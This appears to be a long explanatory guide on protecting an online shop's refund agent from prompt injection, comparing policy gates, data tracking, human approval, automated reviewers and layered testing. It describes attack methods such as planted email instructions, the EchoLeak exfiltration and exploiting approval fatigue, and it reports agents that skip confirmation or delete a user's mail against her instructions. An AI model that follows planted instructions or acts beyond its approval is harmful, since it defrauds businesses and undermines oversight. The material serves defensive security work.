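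Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on 100 attacks, half direct and half indirect, and 50 ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 17%, and enforcing it outside the model reduced the rate to 4%. The prompt cost nothing in completed tasks, but the full guard did, with all four models:

| Model | Attack success rate, without and with AIRGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
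|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22%, 4% | 86%, 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27%, 3% | 90%, 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18%, 6% | 94%, 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7%, 1% | 90%, 72% |

AIRGuard's trade-off between security and ordinary work looks good for GPT-5.3-codex. It looks much less attractive for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 18 percentage points while the guard prevented six attacks in a hundred. All four models that Qin and colleagues tested are hosted. An open-weight model that is easier to hijack might benefit more from the guard. In a second benchmark, most of the attacks that still succeeded against the two GPT models did so because AIRGuard didn't classify the decisive action as risky. A gate that depends on assessing risk can therefore fail in some of the same ways as a filter.

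*Progent* (2025) has a language model write rules for each request, specifying which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. In its own tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of useful work. Most of the failures involved harmful calls that closely resembled legitimate ones. Progent can also update its rules during a task, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the model doing this may loosen them if it reads planted text. The shop would be safer with a few rules that its staff write once, since refunds don't change much from day to day.

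A company can test its gate by sending harmful actions directly to it, without first having to fool the model. Fokou (2026) did this in *PARALLAX* with 280 harmful actions, and the gate blocked 98.9% of them in its default configuration. Fokou built the system being tested, so the score may be too high, but the method is cheap and gives the same result whichever model the company uses.

### Tracking where data came from

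The refund gate works because someone thought to write a rule about payment methods. Data-origin tracking can protect against a wider range of attacks with more general rules, such as "never send money to an account number that came from an email".

The best-known design is CaMeL, which uses two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the first model writes a plan using only the user's request. The second reads untrusted material but can't call any tools. A separate program carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

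For the refund agent, the plan might be to extract the order number from the email, look up the order, send the refund to the original payment method and reply to the customer. The second model would read the planted instruction but could only return an order number. The payment method would come from the shop's database, and no step in the plan would request a list of customers. But an honest customer whose bank card has expired couldn't get a refund to a new one.

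*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which labels data by whether it is trustworthy and whether it is secret. The trust label would stop a refund to a card number from the email. The secrecy label would stop the agent from putting other customers' details in a reply, even to an address on the allowlist.

Tracking works less well when a model rewrites the data. Ordinary programs copy values exactly, so software can follow them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that an agent may paraphrase, summarise or translate what it reads, or let it influence a choice without copying any of it. For example, an email might persuade the agent to treat a request as urgent and skip an optional check. Every value in the resulting tool call could still come from a trusted source.

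A fixed plan can also prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59 and let 24 attacks through.

AgentDojo may even overstate how well these designs work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as purchases where a website tells the agent to log in first. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of them. It completed 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. With CaMeL, the other three models they tested, including the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, also completed none. These are older models,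 and Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, although asking might have helped them complete some tasks in real use. Newer models would still face the basic difficulty of writing a complete plan before reading anything.

The protection also depends on how a company builds it. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to command-line agents and tested each against 200 attacks on each of five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. These results apply only to those adaptations, but they are a good reason for a company to test its own version before relying on the original's published rate.

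A fixed plan probably suits the refund agent, which does much the same thing with every email. It would be a much worse fit for a general office assistant, which often can't know what to do until it has read the message.

### Permitted actions and harmful answers

Suppose the customer's item isn't broken, and the planted text only makes the model accept the claim without asking for a photograph. The agent refunds £40 to the card that paid for the order. The login allows the refund, the amount and payment method match the records, and the order number is the only value taken from the email. Every control permits the refund, and the shop loses £40. The shop can limit its total losses by capping refunds per customer or holding larger ones for a person to approve, but fixed rules can't establish whether the item was broken.

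Allowlists of recipients have a similar problem. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), Lily is the right recipient for some legitimate tasks and the wrong one in an attack. An allowlist that includes Lily lets the attack through, and one that omits Lily blocks the legitimate tasks. On a benchmark built around cases like this, Progent stopped 97.7% of attacks but completed only 69.2% of ordinary tasks.

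Two permitted actions can also be harmful together. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) observes that a harmless source of data and a harmless destination can combine into a leak. The refund agent has to read customers' addresses and reply to emails, but it shouldn't send one customer's address to another. A gate that checks each call separately would miss this, but secrecy labels or a gate that keeps a history could catch it. AIRGuard, for example, looks for sequences such as reading a secret and then sending something over the network.

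Controls on actions do little to prevent harm in the text of an answer. In the LeanGuard tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate, and none changed any records. In 158 of them, the gate hadn't allowed a single tool call. The agents did harm through what they wrote, such as by misstating a bill, inventing a company policy or asking for card details under a false pretext. Among the benchmark's customer service and travel attacks scored only on the text, the gate cut the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%. A refund agent with excellent controls on payments could still tell a customer to send their card number to a stranger, so the shop would also need a filter on outgoing replies.

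The best-known case of data leaving through a permitted channel is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could read an organisation's private data and make network requests, and *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an attacker could combine these abilities to extract the data without the user clicking on anything. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw, and Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals used it.

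An agent built on a downloaded model can have the same combination of abilities as Copilot, which is a hosted product. Microsoft found and fixed the flaw for Copilot's customers, but the deployer of a downloaded model would have to do this itself. The refund agent's replies are one channel through which data could leak, and the shop can't close it without ending the service. It could narrow the channel by having ordinary code fill in a standard reply, so that the model chooses only between a few outcomes such as "refund approved" and "more information needed". The agent then couldn't put a customer list in an email, but it also couldn't answer an unusual question.

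## Human approval of consequential actions

Some actions are too risky for an agent to take alone but too useful to forbid. The refund agent will sometimes need to refund £400, and no fixed rule can establish whether the item arrived broken. The shop's policy gate can hold the refund call until a person approves it.

### How a hold works

When the gate holds a refund, the harness saves the exact call, including the amount, the card and the order number, and shows it to a member of staff. If they approve, the harness should run the saved call, because the model could generate a different amount if asked to propose the call again.

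If the reviewer refuses an action, the harness tells the model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for other routes after a denial. That can be useful, but a shop's agent that is refused one £400 refund might propose ten of £40, so the shop's limits should apply to each customer's total.

An approval can cover one call, a whole plan or everything the agent does in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce interruptions but silently widen what the agent can do unchecked. If a worker allows all outgoing email in the morning, that approval also covers any email a planted instruction makes the agent send that afternoon. Any action consequential enough to hold for approval should therefore need a new approval for each call.

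If nobody answers an approval request, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal. Claude Code's automated reviewer hands over to a person after repeated blocks. If there is no way to ask anyone, the program ends the process, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The shop could queue the refund and tell the customer that staff will look at it. If someone approves it two days later, the gate should check the order again before paying, because a colleague may already have issued the refund.

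### Why the harness has to enforce the hold

Some developers train the model to ask before it acts. This helps with risky actions that no rule covers, but a hijacked model may not ask, and even one that hasn't been hijacked sometimes fails to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

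OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) report how often the company's hosted models ask for approval when they should.

| Type of action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All actions that need confirmation | 91.0% | 93% |
| Financial transactions | 100.0% | 98% |
| High-stakes messages | 99.9% | 99% |

The tests may have changed between the two cards, and OpenAI said that the 91.0% understated the true rate. Still, the results show little sign of progress over the year. A model that asks first 98% of the time would make about 20 out of 1,000 payments without asking. Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

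None of these rates applies to a downloaded model, which may ask for approval much less often. A deployer could measure its own model's rate, but it would do better to have the harness hold the calls until a human approves them, because then the rate doesn't matter.

### Choosing what to hold

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person for approval. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For an agent that reads strangers' emails, the decision should also depend on whether the action reaches outside the organisation and whether untrusted material influenced it.

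For calls that the gate hasn't already blocked, a company could use this rule:

1. Let the call run if the company can fully undo it before it affects anyone outside.
2. Otherwise, hold it if a mistake could cost more than a set limit, such as £500.
3. Use a much lower limit, such as £50, if untrusted material influenced the call.
4. Hold any call that could send private information outside, unless fixed rules determine both the recipient and the content.

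| Action | Can the company undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Reaches outside? | Untrusted influence? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an email to another folder | Yes | Almost none | No | Yes | Run |
| Refund £40 to the original card | Not reliably | £40 | Yes | Yes | Run |
| Refund £400 to the original card | Not reliably | £400 | Yes | Yes | Hold |
| Reply to a supplier in the model's own words | No | Could reveal private mail | Yes | Yes | Hold |
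| Send weekly sales figures to a fixed list of managers | No | Small | No | No | Run |
| Delete a shared folder that has no backup, at a worker's request | No | Possibly thousands of pounds | No | No | Hold |

The amounts are only examples. A company can choose its own by applying the rule to last month's actions and counting how many approval requests staff would have had to read each day.

The safest assumption is that untrusted material influences every call the agent makes after reading it. In a long session, that soon means almost every call, so the harness should start each task with a new prompt.

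*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a rule of this kind with an agent that always obeyed the attacker. Holding only the most severe actions for approval added nothing to a strict policy gate, because the gate had already blocked every severe attack. Holding milder actions as well, once the agent had read untrusted text, cut successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7% of episodes and required staff to answer about 0.57 requests per ordinary task. But Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, and real people seem to do much worse.

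### How well people judge requests

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

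The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, approval that misses about six in seven dangerous commands is a very weak safeguard.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer might approve even more, so this rate doesn't show that users are careless. Their settings are better evidence of how careful they are. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

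People did better in Yan's study, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant in a short simulation of one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

| Method | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
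|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and the person decides on the rest | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Some approvals were probably deliberate, since most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the 40% to 32%. Yan's participants may have blocked more than Anthropic's testers partly because the prompts were in plain language and over a third of the actions were excessive. Dangerous requests should be much rarer in a real deployment, which probably makes them easier to miss.

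Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to keep developers from approving its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

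Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a company can't ensure close review just by warning its staff about the risks.

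### Fatigue and misleading descriptions

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, not growing trust in the agent. A company therefore shouldn't remove a hold just because staff have approved the last 200 requests.

Some approval requests are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the command doesn't show what the script will do. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

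A hijacked model could also mislead the worker by describing a reply as confirmation of a delivery date when the reply also contains a confidential price list. The harness should build the approval request from the saved call and clearly label any explanation written by the model.

The closest evidence on misleading descriptions comes from automated reviewers. Anthropic hides Claude Code's messages from the classifier that reviews its actions, so that the agent can't argue for a bad decision. The classifier did worse on a test of actions that went too far when it was also given those messages and the results of tool calls. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the agent's framing influenced the classifier's decisions. People might be affected in the same way, but this experiment didn't test them.

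### Better requests and second reviewers

Yan's results give little support for asking people less often as a response to fatigue. When a model screened the actions first, people saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, yet they approved slightly more of the excessive actions. An 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter much, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

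Setting rules in advance was less effective because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Yan recruited extra participants for this group only, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. A company should set firm limits wherever it already knows which actions to allow, instead of leaving each case to whoever sees the prompt.

People may review an agent's work more carefully when asked to approve a whole plan rather than each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they have noticed a danger. A worker also can't approve a very detailed plan for handling an email before the agent has read it.

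An approval request should show the exact action, where it came from and whether anyone can undo it. For the £400 refund, staff could see the amount and card, the £40 order total from the shop's records, and the sentence in the customer's email that asked for the money. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line.

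Some indirect evidence supports showing more detail in approval requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved four sensitive types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. These developers may simply be more careful, though, and people won't read a request that is too long.

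A second reviewer is common for important changes. Half of the developers in the survey said they required extra human review for high-risk changes, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether it worked. If two people each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands independently, both would miss:

0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 75%

If two reviewers made independent errors, together they would catch about 25% of the commands that should be blocked, up from 13.6% for one reviewer. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both would tend to miss the same commands and each might rely on the other. A second review helps more when the first person is misusing the agent. It should also help if the second reviewer has information the first lacks, such as a supplier's verified contact details.

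### Automated review as a substitute

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files. The remaining actions go to the classifier, whose input is the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A quick check flags suspicious calls, and the classifier reasons about those before deciding whether to block them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again.

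The classifier blocked 937 (89.0%) of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so blocking every command that either caught would have raised the detection rate to only 89.6%.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, sometimes because it treated approval of a similar action as consent.

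OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex also reduced successful attacks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex had full access, and in 5.83% when Codex used automated review. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, so the current rate may differ.

This is good evidence for using automated review where people would otherwise approve prompts without reading them, but weaker evidence for replacing a careful person. Anthropic was testing its own product, and an attack designed for auto mode later succeeded in most of a small number of runs. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

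A company running an open-weight model could copy the design by using a guard model to review calls that are neither clearly safe nor important enough for a person to see. It would need to measure its own guard model's errors, because Anthropic's 89% depends on Anthropic's classifier and instructions. The guard model should be able to block a call or send it to a person, but not approve one that the rules reserve for a person.

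### Where approval cannot help

An attacker who controls the agent can keep asking for approval. If a reviewer misses each harmful request 10% of the time, independently, the chance of approving at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker facing no policy gate obtained a severe action in 92.6% of episodes when reviewers never tired and in 100% when they did. With reviewers who tired, a limit of one approval request per episode cut the rate to 17.3%. The harness should therefore refuse further requests after a small number, but it still needs the policy gate.

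Honest agents can also produce more output than people can review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel, and warns that approvals people click through may create only an illusion of oversight. A shop whose agent changes 5,000 prices overnight would do better to limit how much each price can change and keep the old prices so it can restore them.

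Approval also fails when the reviewer can't judge the action. A customer service worker can compare a refund with an order, but probably can't tell whether a database command will delete the right records. Expertise doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. If a thief uses a real supplier's mailbox to request a change to its bank details, even an expert who reads the whole request may approve the payment. To catch the fraud, someone needs to phone the supplier on a number the company already has.

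## Putting the layers together and testing them

Suppose the online shop builds its refund agent on gpt-oss-120b and runs it on its own server. The shop has to choose its layers of protection, add them in a sensible order, and test how well they work together.

### Assembling the agent

The shop should start with the measures that make later ones unnecessary. If it removes a tool, nobody has to write rules for that tool or approve its use. Once a policy gate limits refunds to the original payment method, the filter no longer has to catch every attempt to redirect a refund. Human approval comes after tool removal and the policy gate because staff can carefully read only a limited number of requests.

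First, the shop lists every tool and everything each tool can reach, which may be more than the agent needs. The list should also show where outsiders can write text. They write emails and attachments, and customers also fill in their own names and delivery notes, so the order database contains untrusted text too.

The shop then removes what the job doesn't require, so the agent gets no browser and no tool for running commands. The small program that looks up orders returns only the sender's orders, without card numbers or home addresses. Attackers can forge a sender's email address, so this program must first confirm with the mail server that the address is genuine. The harness starts a new prompt for each email.

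The gate should check permissions at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a support agent whose owner checks permissions only at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling tool, the agent keeps relying on the old permissions, and the attacker then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

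Before choosing which actions to hold, the shop should estimate the workload. Suppose it receives 200 emails a day. Six lead to refunds above £50, 20 need a reply that no template covers, and the filter wrongly flags two. At two minutes each, these 28 items take 56 minutes. If the shop lowered the refund limit to £20 and 40 refunds exceeded it, staff would have 62 items and about two hours of work, and they would probably read each one less carefully.

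| Step | The shop's configuration | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List tools and data | Mailbox, order lookup, refund service, outgoing mail; a note of every field that customers can write | A tool that nobody listed |
| 2. Remove | No browser, command tool or shared memory; lookups limited to the verified sender's orders | Fraud from a customer's own mailbox |
| 3. Set gates | Refunds only to the original payment method, up to the amount paid minus earlier refunds; £100 a month per customer; replies only to the sender | A small refund on a false claim |
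| 4. Place filters | An injection detector on emails and attachments; a check on outgoing text; staff handle flagged emails | Attacks unlike those the filters can detect |
| 5. Hold actions | Refunds above £50; replies in the model's own words | Approval of a convincing fraud |
| 6. Log | Prompts, proposed calls, filter scores, gate decisions, approvals, results and software versions | Misuse of the logs, which contain customers' data |
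| 7. Test | Attacks and ordinary emails, on a copy with a fake refund service | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| 8. Watch | Alerts for unusual refund totals, repeated blocks and missing filter verdicts | Losses too small to trigger an alert |
| 9. Respond | A named person on call; automatic loss of refund access after £2,000 in a day | Losses before the cut-off |

The amounts are examples, and the shop will probably change some of them after testing. The shop should finish all nine steps before the agent handles real money, because it can't investigate an attack that it didn't log.

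### Calculating the combined protection

Suppose an attack gets past the model 5% of the time, the filter 20%, the gate 10% and the reviewer 30%. These rates are invented. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all four is:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

A success rate of 0.03% is three attacks in 10,000. But if every attack that beats the model also beats every other layer, the rate is 5%, about 167 times as high. It can't be higher than that, because every successful attack has to beat the model. It could also be below 0.03% if the layers have different weaknesses.

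Failures can overlap even when the layers work in completely different ways, because some kinds of attack are harder for all of them. Suppose one attack in ten stays within the gate's rules, for example by falsely claiming that a £40 item arrived broken. The other nine break a rule, and the gate stops them all. Each layer still has the same average failure rate as before:

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Gets past the model | Gets past the filter | Gets past the gate | Gets past the reviewer | Gets past all four |
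|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within the rules | 10% | 23% | 65% | 100% | 75% | 11.2% |
| Breaks a rule | 90% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| All attacks | 100% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 1.1% |

The overall rate is now 1.1%, about 37 times the figure for independent layers. An attacker who learns to send only the first kind succeeds 11.2% of the time and has about a 70% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The shop therefore can't estimate its own failure rate by multiplying published ones.

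### Layers that rely on similar models

Overlap is especially likely when two layers use similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid this.

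Shared training data is a plausible cause, though nobody has isolated its effect. A different type of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident grading errors of a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two layers with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

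chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they fail independently. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

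If the shop's model and filter had those correlations, an attack would get past both 4.1% of the time if they were from the same family and 3.3% if they were from different families, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. These figures are only illustrations, because judging factual claims is different from resisting attacks.

In the experiments, mixing model families made little difference, and differences in accuracy between models mattered more. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

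If the shop's agent runs gpt-oss, an equally accurate filter from another developer would be a somewhat better choice than gpt-oss-safeguard. The two models are closely related, and an attacker can download them and look for text that fools both. But the shop shouldn't accept a much less accurate filter for the sake of variety. The shop's gate is a more valuable second layer than the filter because it is ordinary code that doesn't interpret the email.

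### Layered defences on real models

Besides simulating human approval, Aljumaily and colleagues built an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools to compare defences inside and outside the model. They wrote four policy gates of increasing strictness and tested them against 33 harmful variations of tool calls. A simple tool allowlist would have admitted 27. Basic checks on the details of each call would have admitted 18, and more careful checks 6. Limiting permissions to the user's task would have admitted 1.

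They then ran the defences with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each combination of model and defence on 156 attacks and 78 ordinary tasks. "Marking" in the table means labelling outside text in the prompt so that the model can recognise it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
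|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Marking and a filter | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Tool allowlist | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Careful checks on each call | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Task permissions, marking and a filter | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

The task-limited gate stopped most attacks even though the models were easy to fool. Behind this gate, the 7B model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, but only 8% succeeded. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker made it write a false one. The low success rates partly reflect the test's design, because the gate's permissions matched the list that Aljumaily and colleagues used to judge which actions were unauthorised, whereas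 a real company's rules will have gaps.

Adding the filter to the gate stopped the remaining attacks. It did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks the 7B model completed, but the 1.5B model's completion rate fell from 71% to 44%. The gate alone had helped the 1.5B model complete more tasks by blocking its mistakes. A company should therefore measure how each extra layer affects task completion with the model it plans to use.

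The filter was the same model as the agent with a different prompt, so two layers that share a model can still be useful together. But the attacks were fixed, and nobody tried to write text that would fool both the agent and the filter. Zero successes in 156 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, or higher if attempts on the same task had similar results.

The real runs contradicted part of the simulation. The simulation assumed that prompts and filters weaken as an attacker persists, so every defence that used only those eventually failed. In projections from the real runs, the attacker's success rate after ten attempts against marking and a filter was 38% for the 1.5B model and 0% for the 7B model.

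Aljumaily and colleagues say they haven't tested human approval or data-origin tracking with a real model. In their simulation, one way of saving reviewers' time was to show them fewer severe actions unless the system had marked the session as containing untrusted text. This made the approval layer depend on tracking. When tracking failed, severe actions succeeded in 7.7% of attacks, compared with 1.7% under the stricter approval rule. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but it still seems right that the shop should hold every refund above £50, even when its software reports that nothing untrusted influenced the request.

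### What OWASP and NIST recommend

In August, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ranking. The examples here apply that ranking to the refund agent.

| Rank | Risk | Example for the refund agent |
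|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Planted instructions in a customer's email |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Another customer's address in a reply |
| 3 | Excessive agency | A refund tool with no limit on the amount |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | A tampered model file |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Fraudulent emails among the examples for fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Thousands of long emails that overload the server |
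| 7 | Misinformation | An invented returns policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A reply that reveals the agent's standing instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Planted text in a searchable store of old emails |
| 10 | Improper output handling | A staff web page that runs code from a reply |

OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. The two don't always match. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded cases. Attacks may be rare so far, or victims may not notice them. The evidence for excessive agency looks stronger. Michael Bargury of Zenity, an AI security company that supports the project, calls it the risk where expert judgement and the incident record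 match most clearly.

Incident records can help rank risks, but they don't show which countermeasures would have worked. OWASP published a separate top ten list of risks for agents in December 2025. OWASP has also taken over an Agent Control Standard intended to help companies enforce rules while an agent runs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has finished less guidance. Its AI centre, CAISI, asked the public for information on agent security in January 2026. NIST plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) So far it has published only an outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) also has a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December.

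The most practical US document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says deployers may also find the practices relevant. It recommends minimal access, a strict list of permitted network connections, a monitored gateway, and a way to stop an agent quickly. It also tells organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors.

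OWASP and the government agencies agree that companies should limit what an agent can do and enforce those limits outside the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, along with logging, monitoring and regular adversarial testing. The agreement between these sources is slightly weaker evidence because the US agencies NSA and CISA helped write both the five-country guidance and the October practices.

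Experiments support some of this advice better than the rest. Gates and narrow permissions have cut successful attacks in several tests, although they often hindered ordinary work too. The evidence for human approval is much weaker, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice on incident response comes largely from ordinary cyber security, where it is well established, but there is little public evidence on how well it works for agents.

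The five-country guidance is also stricter than many companies will want. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which could rule out an agent that handles customers' data and money. The shop can reduce the risks to both with narrow lookups and small refund limits, but it should also take seriously the suggestion of simpler tools. A returns form and ordinary code could probably handle many of its refunds without a language model.

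### Testing the whole system

The shop should test the agent with the harness, prompt, filters and rules it will actually use. It can replace the refund service with a fake one and fill a copy of the order database with invented customers. Before running its own tests, CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding new attacks, such as stealing a whole database. It published the improved version, which the shop could adapt by adding its own tools.

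The testers need goals that would hurt this particular business, such as redirecting a refund, obtaining another customer's address, or making the agent ask a customer for card details. They should know the gate's rules and have copies of the model and filter, since a serious attacker could download both. They should revise their attacks after each failure. To check whether an attack works more generally, they can develop it on some emails and test it on others.

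Testers need to try each attack several times because the model's output varies. Suppose they try 40 attacks 15 times each, for 600 attempts, and 30 of those attempts (5%) get past the model. The filter misses 120 of the 600 attempts, or 20%, but it misses 18 of the 30 that got past the model, or 60%. So 3% of attempts get past both layers, three times the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

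The shop needs the second miss rate, which it can measure only by running the filter on attacks that beat the model. It can then test the gate on attacks that beat both the model and the filter. Testing only the complete system would reveal much less. To show that attacks succeed no more than 0.03% of the time overall, the shop would need about 10,000 independent attempts with no successes.

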